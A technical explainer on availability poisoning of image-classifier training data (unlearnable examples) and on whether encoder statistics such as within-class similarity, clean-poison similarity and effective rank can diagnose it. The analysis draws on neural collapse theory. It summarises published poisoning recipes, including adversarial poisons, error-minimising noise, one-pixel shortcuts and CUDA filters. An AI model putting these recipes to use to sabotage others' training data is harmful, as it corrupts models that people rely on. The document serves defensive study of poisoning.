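# Diagnosing poisoned training from an encoder's representations: within-class similarity, clean-poison similarity and effective rank

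## Poisoned images, shortcuts and what an encoder learns

An availability poison is a small change to the images of a training set, designed to make models trained on them fail on ordinary images. The labels are unchanged, and the images look much the same to a person. Researchers also call such data unlearnable examples, and the practice delusive or indiscriminate poisoning. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A common image network trained on the altered set reached 6.25% accuracy on new images, compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for guessing.

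### Encoders and how people train them

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image's pixels into a vector, called the image's representation. In ResNet-18, the network that most of this research uses, the vector has 512 numbers. A small classifier on top, usually a single linear layer, predicts the class from this vector. The vector is the small classifier's only input, so it cannot use any information the encoder discards.

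Supervised training fits both parts together. The network predicts the label of each training image, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the given label, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The network can learn to use anything in the pixels that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the object.

Contrastive training uses no labels. A program makes two altered views of each image by cropping, flipping, blurring and shifting colours. The loss falls when the encoder gives the two views similar vectors and gives views of different images dissimilar ones. To evaluate the encoder, researchers freeze it and use labels to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its outputs.

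The choice of images used to fit the probe can affect its score. He, Zha and Katabi (*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, 2022) fitted the probe on clean data in their tests on new tasks. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (*Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*) fitted theirs on the poisoned images and tested it on clean ones. A probe fitted on poisoned images can pick up any trace of the poison that the encoder has kept, so a low score may be partly due to the probe.

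Adversarial training adds a search to each step. Before every update, the program looks for the change to each image, within a small budget ρ, that raises the loss most, and then trains on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training was originally meant to make networks resist tampering at test time. It differs from training on a poisoned set, even though some poisons are also image changes that raise the loss. Fowl and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps updating the changes as the network learns, so the network has to classify correctly everywhere in a neighbourhood around each image, whereas a poisoned image is a single fixed point to fit.

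### The two-level problem and seven poisons

The poisoner chooses a change δᵢ for each training image, no larger than a bound ε. Someone else then trains a model on the result. The poisoner's aim is a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

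The part after "where" is ordinary training, which finds the weights θ* that best fit the changed images. The part before it selects the changes for which those weights do worst on clean images from the distribution D. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network, because each update to the changes would require a gradient through the entire training run. Poisoners use methods that need less computation, and seven of them recur in the research on representations.

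- Adversarial poisons come from Fowl and colleagues. The poisoner trains a network on clean images, freezes it, and takes 250 small steps on each image to raise that network's loss or to push its guess towards a chosen wrong class.
- Error-minimising noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced, goes in the opposite direction. The poisoner alternates between training a network for a few steps and changing the images to lower its loss further, until hardly any error remains to learn from.
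- Robust error-minimising noise is the answer of Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, to adversarial training. They choose the noise so that the loss stays low even after an adversary has altered the poisoned image.
- Linearly separable patterns need no network at all. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, draw random points around the corners of a hypercube, one corner for each class, and turn them into faint image patterns.
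- For the one-pixel shortcut, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, set one pixel to the same extreme colour at the same place in every image of a class. They search for the place and colour where the change is large and varies little across the class.
- CUDA, short for convolution-based unlearnable dataset, is a blur. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, use a private key to generate one small random filter for each class and run every image of the class through it.
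- Contrastive poisoning, by He and colleagues, applies the error-minimising recipe to the contrastive loss, and carries the gradient back through the cropping and colour shifts so that the poison survives them.

The first six of these target supervised training, as Styborski and co-authors note in a supplement to their paper, and the last targets contrastive training. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) found in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that on CIFAR-10 most of the supervised poisons do little against contrastive training, that contrastive poisoning is much less effective against supervised training, and that CUDA does the most damage across both. One explanation for the first finding, from He and colleagues, is that supervised poisons form clusters that match the class labels, which contrastive training never uses.

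Huang, Ma and colleagues reported that loss-raising noise, made separately for each image, does not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues based a successful method on such noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the disagreement to the number of steps used to make the noise, which was 20 in the failed attempt and 250 in the successful one.

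### Why networks learn the pattern first

A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in ordinary data. In a common example, most cows in a training set stand on grass, so a network can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on images of cows without grass.

Availability poisons deliberately plant a feature of this kind. Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the changes that several published poisons make to images, without the images themselves, giving each change the label of its image. The model reached 100% training accuracy on nearly all the poisons and 91.5% on the hardest, which were adversarial poisons with no chosen target class. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a linear model reached 49.9%. To test whether separability causes the damage or is only a by-product, they also made patterns designed only to be separable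 and to survive the usual cropping and flipping. These patterns did as much damage as the optimised poisons.

An easy feature can crowd out a useful one because the network learns it first. A pattern shared by a whole class predicts the label every time and barely varies, so every image in the class pushes the weights in much the same direction. The look of a dog changes with pose, breed and light, so the pushes partly cancel. The network therefore reduces the loss fastest by learning the pattern, and once the loss is near zero, little gradient remains for learning about dogs. Measurements by Wu and colleagues fit this account. When training accuracy first reached 90%, a network trained on one-pixel data had moved much less from its starting weights than one trained on clean data. A network trained on clean images classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so a better solution existed,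 but training on the poisoned set stopped before reaching it.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a network's predictions follow the image or the change added to it. They moved each image's change onto a different image and kept the label that went with the change. For one-pixel changes, a network trained on clean images predicted the change's label 9.82% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while a network trained on one-pixel data predicted it 72.43% of the time. A network trained on error-minimising noise and tested on its own shuffled noise did so 48.97% of the time. The two poisoned networks had learned their patterns, but neither relied on the pattern alone.

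The word "shortcut" fits adversarial poisons less well. Fowl and colleagues argue that the changes these poisons make to images carry real features of the wrong class. When they altered dog images towards "cat" but kept the label "dog", the trained network classified clean cats as dogs. When they gave the poisoned images the labels that the original network assigned to them, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A network that had learned only a meaningless pattern would guess on clean images, so accuracy below the guessing rate suggests that the network learned something about real objects and attached it to the wrong labels. The changes are still close to linearly separable, so the shortcut and real-feature accounts are compatible, but they imply different things about what the encoder has learned.

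The usual training records show none of this, so a developer who has only the poisoned data would see a fast, successful training run. Fowl and colleagues' network scored 99.99% on its poisoned training images and 6.16% on the clean originals of those images. Holding back part of the data for validation does not help if that part is poisoned too. Sadasivan and colleagues trained a network on CUDA images and tested it on new images blurred with the filters matching their classes, where it scored 99.91%. It scored 18.48% on clean images and 2.53% when the filters were swapped between classes. Blur alone did not cause the drop on clean images, since accuracy on them was 90.47% when all classes were trained with the same filter.

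### How backdoors differ

A backdoor also poisons the training data, but the model keeps its ordinary accuracy and misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a small patch, is present. A test on clean images therefore misses a backdoor, though it would expose an availability poison. Yu and colleagues add that a backdoor repeats one trigger across many images, while the more advanced availability poisons change each image differently. They also distinguish the two by whether the change is visible, but this is less reliable because stronger CUDA filters blur images noticeably and some triggers are faint.

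Availability poisons also differ from backdoors in needing nearly all of the data to be poisoned. When Huang and colleagues put error-minimising noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, the network still reached 86.85% accuracy on clean images, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. The network learned little from the poisoned images but could still learn from the rest. Liu and colleagues describe this as a basic property of availability poisons. A backdoor can work when only a small part of the data is poisoned, because it doesn't have to replace what the network learns from the other images.

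### Who makes these poisons, and how well they hold up

Most papers present the poisons as protection. They cite a company that collected more than three billion face images from the internet, without consent, to train a commercial recognition system. A person could poison photographs before posting them, and Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could do so for all their users, partly to protect privacy and partly to keep rivals from training on the data. A saboteur could use the same techniques. Styborski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that fails to recognise real stop signs because it was trained on poisoned pictures of them. Papers use the word "attacker" differently depending on the motive they assume. Liu and colleagues use it for the person who scrapes the data, while Sadasivan and colleagues use it for the person who poisons it.

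By 2026, the poisons took little compute to make. Liu and colleagues use a linear model to make theirs for CIFAR-10 in under a minute of GPU time, while robust error-minimising noise takes more than 15 hours. They also found that several older poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones, which agrees with the earlier results on separability. Other work applies such poisons to 3D point clouds and image segmentation, and *UTOPIA* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends them to tabular data of the kind banks and hospitals keep.

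Poisoning is unlikely to protect images for long, because a trainer can wait for a better countermeasure, while the owner cannot alter a picture that is already public. Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy for most of the seven poisons on small images, though it requires a lot of computing and itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Image compression works against many of them. CUDA held up better than most at first, but Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, made its images far more useful for training by sharpening them and filtering their frequencies.

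A classifier's failure is also weak evidence that the encoder beneath it is bad. Huang and colleagues poisoned the photographs of 50 people in a face collection with more than 10,000 others. The trained network recognised those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. They also tested verification, which compares the encoder's vectors for two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Verification still worked well on the 50 people, because the clean faces had been enough to train a good encoder. When Huang and colleagues poisoned every face, verification fell almost to chance. Accuracy alone would not have separated these cases, and a developer with no clean images cannot measure clean accuracy. Researchers have therefore also examined the vectors, measuring how similar they are for images of one class, how close an image's vector is to that of its poisoned copy,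 and how many dimensions the vectors use. Can these measurements show that a network has learned a shortcut?

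## How the three statistics are computed

To compute any of the three statistics, a researcher freezes a trained encoder, passes a set of images through it and keeps one vector per image. Within-class similarity and clean-poison similarity compare these vectors in pairs, while effective rank describes the whole collection. Effective rank requires only the images, and within-class similarity also requires their labels. Clean-poison similarity requires the unpoisoned originals, which someone who has downloaded a poisoned dataset does not have.

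### Two averages of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let xᵢ be a clean image, xᵢ′ its poisoned copy, yᵢ its label and f the encoder. The two statistics are then

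$$S_{\text{within}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j,\;y_i=y_j}\cos\big(f(x'_i),f(x'_j)\big)\qquad\quad S_{\text{clean-poison}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\cos\big(f(x'_i),f(x_i)\big)$$

Styborski and colleagues compute both at the output of a ResNet-18 encoder.

Within-class similarity can be computed from the mean of a class's vectors, without comparing every pair of images. This saves a lot of computation, because the 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class form about 12.5 million pairs. Each of the n vectors in a class is scaled to length 1, and the scaled vectors are averaged to get a mean vector m. The average similarity over all pairs of different images in the class is then exactly (n‖m‖² − 1)/(n − 1), which is close to ‖m‖² for large n. The length of m is near 1 when the vectors point in similar directions, and smaller when they point in many directions and partly cancel.

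Clean-poison similarity needs only one comparison per image, but the clean and poisoned copies must be resized and cropped the same way, or the mismatch will lower the similarity. Cropping can also remove the poison. When Styborski and colleagues test on CIFAR-10, they keep the central 28 by 28 pixels of each 32 by 32 image. That crop would remove a one-pixel shortcut in the outer two rows, so the two copies would be identical and their similarity would be 1 whatever the encoder had learned.

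A standard ResNet-18 sets negative values to zero before its final averaging step, so none of its 512 outputs can be negative. The vectors of two unrelated images therefore tend to have a similarity well above 0, and 0 is not a natural baseline for either average. For comparison, two lists of 512 independent draws from an exponential distribution have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The within-class similarity is hard to interpret without the between-class similarity, which is the same average over pairs of poisoned images with different labels.

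### A toy model of the two similarities

A toy model makes the problem concrete. It is only an illustration and describes no real network. Suppose that the encoder gives each poisoned image a vector of length 1, made of three parts at right angles to one another:

$$f(x'_i)=a\,u_{y_i}+b\,v_i+c\,w,\qquad a^2+b^2+c^2=1$$

The first part, u, is the encoder's response to the poison's class pattern. It is the same for every image of a class and at right angles to the response for any other class. The second part, v, is specific to the image and at right angles to that of every other image. The third, w, is common to all images. The clean copy has no class pattern, so its vector is b vᵢ + c w. Multiplying out the products gives three results:

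- Two poisoned images of one class share the class pattern and the common part, so within-class similarity is a² + c².
- Two poisoned images of different classes share only the common part, so between-class similarity is c².
- An image and its poisoned copy share the second and third parts, whose product is b² + c². The clean vector has length √(b² + c²), and dividing by it leaves a clean-poison similarity of √(b² + c²).

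The model can also be used to calculate the three parts from measured similarities. For supervised training on seven poisons, Styborski and colleagues report an average within-class similarity of 0.78 and an average clean-poison similarity of 0.70. Squaring 0.70 gives b² + c² = 0.49, so a² = 0.51. Subtracting that from 0.78 gives c² = 0.27, which leaves b² = 0.22. About a third of the within-class similarity (0.27 out of 0.78) is therefore unrelated to class and would be present between any two images.

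These values depend on the model's assumptions. A real encoder may also respond to features of the object, such as a dog's ears, that are common to the class and remain in the clean copy. If such features form a fourth part, d², the class pattern still accounts for 0.51, but the 0.27 becomes c² + d². Only the between-class similarity, which is still c², can separate the two. The 0.70 is also a mean over seven poisons, and because the formula squares it, the average a² is at most 0.51. The more the seven values differ, the further the average falls below that. Finally, the model assumes that a poison adds to the vector without weakening the rest of it. If the poisoned pattern suppressed the image-specific part, the same two similarities would imply a different split.

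Clean-poison similarity is easy to misread when the common part is large. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has a = b = 0 and c = 1, so its clean-poison similarity is 1 even though it has learned nothing. Its within-class and between-class similarities are also 1, and the high between-class similarity shows that the encoder does not separate the classes.

An encoder close to this extreme can give a more misleading result. Let c² = 0.98, a² = 0.015 and b² = 0.005. The poison then accounts for three quarters of what distinguishes one image from another, yet clean-poison similarity is √0.985, or about 0.99. Subtracting the common part from both vectors before comparing them lowers the similarity to 0.50. The published definitions do not include this subtraction, so a high clean-poison similarity is reassuring only if different images also have clearly different vectors.

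### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors spread over. To compute it, a researcher puts the N vectors into a matrix Z, with one row per image and d columns. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the rows extend furthest, and assigns each direction k a singular value σₖ. The square of σₖ is the sum of the squared coordinates of all the rows along direction k.

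The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a replacement for signal processing, where a common task is to find the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Because rank is a whole number, a method that improves its answer in small steps has nothing to follow. Rank also ignores size, so a direction that carries a trace of noise counts as much as the largest. Their definition takes three steps. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, compute the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, and take the exponential:

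$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\qquad \operatorname{erank}(Z)=e^{H}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is log k, and its exponential, the effective rank, is k. If the k nonzero values are unequal, the effective rank is less than k and usually not a whole number.

Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank is always between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only if just one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the ordinary rank only if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Multiplying the whole matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change the effective rank, because each singular value keeps the same share of the total. Rotating the vectors doesn't change it either, because rotation doesn't change the singular values. Ignoring rotation is useful when comparing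 encoders, since two training runs can learn the same arrangement of images in differently oriented coordinates.

Their example is a 4 by 4 correlation matrix for variables arranged in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The ordinary rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 but falls to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and to 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, where the variables nearly repeat one another.

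Vectors can have a low effective rank without lying on a flat surface with that many dimensions. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, gives the example of an elongated ellipsoid that has an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a disc. He also stresses that the measure doesn't distinguish signal from noise. Random noise weakens the correlations between variables, which raises the effective dimensionality. An encoder's high effective rank may therefore come from useful features, noise or many different poison patterns.

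### Singular values or their squares

The formula applies to any matrix, and researchers have applied it to two different ones. Some use the matrix of vectors, Z. Others use the d by d matrix ZᵀZ/N, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of Z, divided by N. Dividing by N does not affect the shares, but squaring does. Suppose that Z has singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1:

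| Values | Shares | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values: 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.571, 0.143, 0.143, 0.143 | 1.154 | 3.17 |
| Their squares: 16, 1, 1, 1 | 0.842, 0.053, 0.053, 0.053 | 0.610 | 1.84 |

Both results come from the same vectors. Squaring the singular values gives the largest ones a greater share of the total, so the second version never exceeds the first. The gap can be far larger with a realistic number of dimensions. If 512 singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first version gives about 117 and the second about 5. A reader who sees an effective rank of 20 in one paper and 100 in another cannot tell which encoder uses more dimensions without knowing which matrix each paper used.

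Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of effective rank supports using the squared singular values, although their definition covers both squared and unsquared values. They draw on a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell about how many coefficients it takes to approximate a random signal. Suppose that a random vector has variance λₖ along its k-th principal direction. Approximating a product of R independent copies of the vector with vanishing error takes K coefficients, and as R grows, the R-th root of K approaches the exponential of the entropy of the λ's. Effective rank is then the average number of significant dimensions per vector. The λ's are variances, which correspond to the squared singular values of Z when the representations have zero mean. The unsquared singular values also give a valid effective rank, but it does not directly have this interpretation in terms of the representations' variances.

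Other measures with similar names use different kinds of entropy. Del Giudice compares several of them on 617,180 people's scores for 30 personality traits. The entropy formula above gives 17.47 effective dimensions. A version that weights large eigenvalues more heavily gives 10.78, and one that uses only the largest eigenvalue gives 4.44.

### The mean, the sample and the layer

Several other choices change the effective rank of the same matrix. The most important is whether to subtract the average vector from every row first. If the vectors have a large common part, as in the toy model, the average vector is long and produces a large singular value. Suppose the singular value of 4 in the example above comes entirely from the average vector. Subtracting the average leaves singular values of 1, 1 and 1, so the effective rank is exactly 3 with or without squaring. Subtraction therefore lowers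 the unsquared version from 3.17 and raises the squared version from 1.84.

For vectors of length 1, the average vector's share of the total squared size equals its squared length. In the toy model with 100 classes, that share is about 0.28. If the image-specific parts spread evenly over 400 directions, the squared version of effective rank is 107 before the average vector is subtracted and 279 after. Real singular values fall off more steeply, but the example shows that two encoders could differ in effective rank mainly because one has a longer average vector. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of different images apart, which tends to shorten the average vector. This alone could explain some of its advantage over supervised training in uncentred effective rank.

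Unless each vector is scaled to length 1, long vectors dominate. An image whose vector is ten times as long as the others contributes a hundred times as much to the squared version. Rescaling individual coordinates also changes the result, since Roy and Vetterli's scale invariance covers only multiplying the whole matrix by a constant. Del Giudice explains this as the choice between covariances, which let the coordinates with the largest variance dominate, and correlations, which give every coordinate equal weight, even one that is mostly noise.

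A small sample lowers the effective rank. The effective rank of N images' representations cannot exceed N, or N − 1 after subtracting the mean. Even well below that limit, the estimate is biased because the large eigenvalues come out too large in a sample and the small ones too small, as Del Giudice notes. The bias is worst when the true values are nearly equal. For example, random vectors spread evenly over 512 dimensions have a true effective rank of 512, but by a standard result on random matrices, the squared version gives about 311 from 512 such vectors, 486 from 5,000 and 507 from 25,600. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) used effective rank to predict the accuracy of encoders trained without labels, and found 25,600 images enough for a highly accurate estimate. If two encoders are compared on samples of different sizes, a difference in effective rank could come from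 the sample sizes alone.

The length of the vectors sets another ceiling. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix Information Theory for Self-Supervised Learning*, make the dependence explicit for vectors of length 1:

$$\operatorname{erank}\Big(\tfrac1N Z^\top Z\Big)=\frac{d}{e^{D}}$$

Here D measures how far the eigenvalues are from being equal, and it is zero when they are equal. An effective rank of 60 therefore reflects more uneven use of the dimensions when there are 2,048 of them than when there are 512.

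The choice of layer affects both the maximum effective rank and what the measurement describes. Contrastive training usually adds a small network, called a projector, after the encoder and computes the loss on the projector's output. Researchers discard the projector after training. Garrido and colleagues measure effective rank at the projector's output and use it to predict how well the encoder's output will serve for classification. Styborski and colleagues measure it at the encoder's output, which lets them compare contrastive training with supervised training, which has no projector. The comparison is still slightly uneven because one linear layer separates the encoder's output from the loss in supervised training, while a three-layer network does in their contrastive training. The contrastive loss therefore shapes the measured vectors less directly.

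Reports of effective rank also need to state which images were used, because a single value for all classes mixes two kinds of spread. Zhang and colleagues define one effective rank for the spread of images around their own class mean, averaged over classes, and another for the spread of the class means. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, the first fell during training while the second rose, so the effective rank of the whole dataset could stay flat while both were changing.

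### Which definition the published figures use

Del Giudice advises authors always to state where their eigenvalues come from, but Styborski and colleagues do not. They give no formula for effective rank, and cite Zhang and colleagues and *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They also do not say whether they subtract the mean or how many images they use.

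Both cited papers compute effective rank from the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ, without subtracting a mean. Zhuo and colleagues, who study training methods that pull two views of an image together without pushing other images away, use normalised outputs. They take the eigenvalues of this matrix and state that these are squared singular values. Zhang and colleagues repeat Roy and Vetterli's general definition and then apply it to the same kind of matrix, though they do subtract the mean in their training loss and in the two class-based measures. They prove that if vectors of length 1 have a centred covariance with the highest possible effective rank and a total variance of at least 1, their mean must be zero. Subtracting the mean makes no difference in this ideal case, but otherwise the two calculations can give different results.

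The table lists the result of each definition for the example with singular values 4, 1, 1 and 1, assuming the 4 comes from the average vector. Nineteen vectors of length 1 can have these singular values, so scaling the vectors to length 1 makes no difference here.

| Source | Matrix | Subtracts the mean? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | Vectors themselves | No | 3.17 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ | No | 1.84 |
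| Zhang and colleagues, main formula | Average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ | No | 1.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues, centred version | Covariance | Yes | 3.00 |
| Del Giudice, covariance version | Covariance | Yes | 3.00 |

Styborski and colleagues most likely used squared singular values, since both papers they cite do so. It is less certain whether they subtracted the mean, though the formula the two papers share does not subtract it. If they didn't, their effective ranks depend partly on how much all the vectors have in common, which also raises both similarity figures.

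## What theory predicts for poisoned and for healthy training

The three statistics can diagnose poisoning only if poisoned training arranges an encoder's vectors differently than ordinary training does. One recent theorem suggests that poisoning makes the vectors within each class cluster unusually tightly. But a larger body of theory predicts tight clusters after any supervised training that runs long enough.

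### Tight classes and lost information

In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose that a successful availability poison lowers the mutual information between the representations of clean images and those of their poisoned copies. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. This explanation does not depend on linear separability. Autoregressive poisons, for example, are less linearly separable than clean CIFAR-10 images, yet they cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%.

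Their theorem gives an upper limit on this information. Let Z be the representation of a clean image, Z′ that of its poisoned copy, d the number of coordinates, and Σ_y the covariance matrix of the poisoned representations in class y. Then

$$I(Z;Z')\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\log\det\Sigma_y+H(Z'\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_y\,C_y\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The determinant of Σ_y is the product of the class's variances along its principal directions, so the second term falls as the class tightens. H(Z′|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about the poisoned vector when the clean one is known. The last term corrects for classes that are not exactly Gaussian, and ε limits how far they can be from Gaussian.

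The proof has three steps:

1. Every vector belongs to one class, so Zhu and colleagues calculate the information within each class and average over the classes.
2. Within a class, the information is the entropy of the poisoned vectors minus H(Z′|Z).
3. They assume that the poisoned vectors of each class nearly follow a Gaussian distribution, and use the Gaussian's entropy, which depends only on d and Σ_y.

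The argument does not need the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so if Σ_y is the actual covariance of the poisoned vectors, the Gaussian's entropy is already an upper limit on theirs and the correction term is unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to normalisation layers, which tend to even out the variances of a network's features. Taken literally, though, the assumption fails for a standard ResNet-18, whose outputs are never negative. A Gaussian gives some probability to negative values, which makes the theorem's measure of distance infinite.

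Two other details need repair. The proof ends by subtracting H(Z′|Z), but the theorem adds it, and the difference matters because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. Averaging over classes also leaves out the information that both vectors carry about the label. For ten equally common classes this is log 10, or about 2.3. With both corrected, the limit is

$$I(Z;Z')\le H(Y)+\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\log\det\Sigma_y-H(Z'\mid Z)$$

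When two poisons are made differently, H(Z′|Z) can differ between them as much as the spread does. Zhu and colleagues treat this term as a constant because it depends only on how the poison is made and how the network is trained. As a one-dimensional example, suppose that within a class the clean value is Gaussian with variance 1, and the poisoned value is s times the clean value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation t. The poisoned variance is then s² + t², and the mutual information between the clean and poisoned values within the class is ½ log(1 + s²/t²).

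| Case | s | t | Variance of poisoned values | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Clean signal weakened | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Signal and noise both shrunk | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.80 |

Dividing both the signal and the noise by 10 cuts the variance to a hundredth but leaves the information unchanged. Within-class similarity ignores the overall length of the vectors, so rescaling whole vectors doesn't affect it. For vectors of length 1, the total variance of a class is about 1 minus its within-class similarity, so a similarity of 0.78 leaves a variance of about 0.22. The encoder could still record a lot about each image in small, precise deviations from the class's shared direction.

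Even if H(Z′|Z) were constant, a falling upper limit would only rule out high values of the information, which might already be far below the limit and not change. The theorem's converse doesn't hold either, because a loose class can carry little information about the clean images if most of its spread is noise.

Zhu and colleagues prove another inequality, under stronger Gaussian assumptions, that connects information with accuracy. The error on clean images is at most the error on poisoned images, minus four times the mutual information, plus four times the label entropy, plus a term for the difference between the two sets of representations. Less information raises this limit, so the clean error can be higher but need not be. With ten equally common classes, four times the label entropy is 9.2, so the limit is above an error rate of 100% unless the information exceeds about 2. The claim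 that tight classes cause the damage therefore needs experimental support. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the information for existing poisons and built a new poison that tightens classes directly.

The proof of the first theorem does not require the second copy to be poisoned. If Z′ represented a slightly cropped clean image, the limit would still fall as the class tightened. Tight classes can therefore indicate poisoning only if healthy training leaves classes looser.

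### Neural collapse after clean training

Healthy supervised training also produces tight classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured three network architectures on seven standard datasets and continued training after the training error had reached zero. The vectors approached a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

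- The vectors of each class converge to their class mean.
- Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and are equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K−1).
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Full collapse gives a within-class similarity of 1, even without poison. A common theoretical model of collapse assumes that training can set the vectors and the classifier's weights directly. If training also penalises large values, collapse is the unique global minimum for both of the usual loss functions, as *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) summarises. The model includes the labels but not the images. An availability poison leaves the labels unchanged, so the model predicts the same arrangement for clean and poisoned data.

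Later theory takes the input images into account. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for these networks are nearly collapsed, and that they get closer to collapse as depth grows. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) gives conditions under which training brings the features of each class to their mean, and shows that training can meet these conditions on certain data with well-separated classes. A planted pattern separates the classes, so poisoning might make collapse easier to reach, but collapse can also happen on clean data.

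Poisoned classes may therefore differ from healthy ones only in how tight they are. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) points out that within-class variation in practice levels off above zero, at a level that depends on the dataset's complexity, the architecture and the training settings. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse. None of these results predicts how much tighter a poisoned class should be. Timing alone could produce a difference. A network fits an easy pattern early, so after the same number of epochs, a poisoned network has trained for longer past zero error than one trained on clean data.

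*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in biased datasets. Shortcut learning produced a feature space that had not collapsed early in training, and this was hard to reverse. One likely reason for the difference is that an availability poison usually covers every image, while the shortcut in a biased dataset usually gives the wrong label for a minority of images, which the network has to fit in some other way.

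New images might separate the poisoned and healthy encoders better than training images, on which both can approach a within-class similarity of 1. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on test images. They argue that full collapse on new images is unrealistic, since it would require even a network trained on ten images to place every new image at the mean of its correct class. A poison pattern is much easier to recognise in new images than the true class of a clean image, as the tests with CUDA showed. The comparison would use new poisoned images for the poisoned encoder and new clean images for the healthy one.

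### Why full collapse gives an effective rank of K − 1

Suppose that K classes have equal numbers of images and that every vector equals its class mean. Subtract the overall mean, and scale the resulting class means to length 1. Their dot products form a K by K matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/(K−1) everywhere else:

$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\,I-\frac{1}{K-1}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

Multiplying G by the vector of all ones gives zero. Multiplying it by any vector whose entries add up to zero gives K/(K−1) times that vector, and there are K−1 independent vectors of this kind. G therefore has K−1 eigenvalues equal to K/(K−1) and one equal to zero. Repeating each class mean once per image multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same number, so the shares stay the same. Each non-zero share is 1/(K−1), so the entropy is log(K−1) and the effective rank is K−1.

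This gives an effective rank of 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. The result is the same whether the calculation uses singular values or their squares, because the non-zero ones are all equal. *Exploring Information-Theoretic Metrics Associated with Neural Collapse in Supervised Training* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gets the same value from the same eigenvalues. It also finds that this entropy alone is not enough to describe neural collapse.

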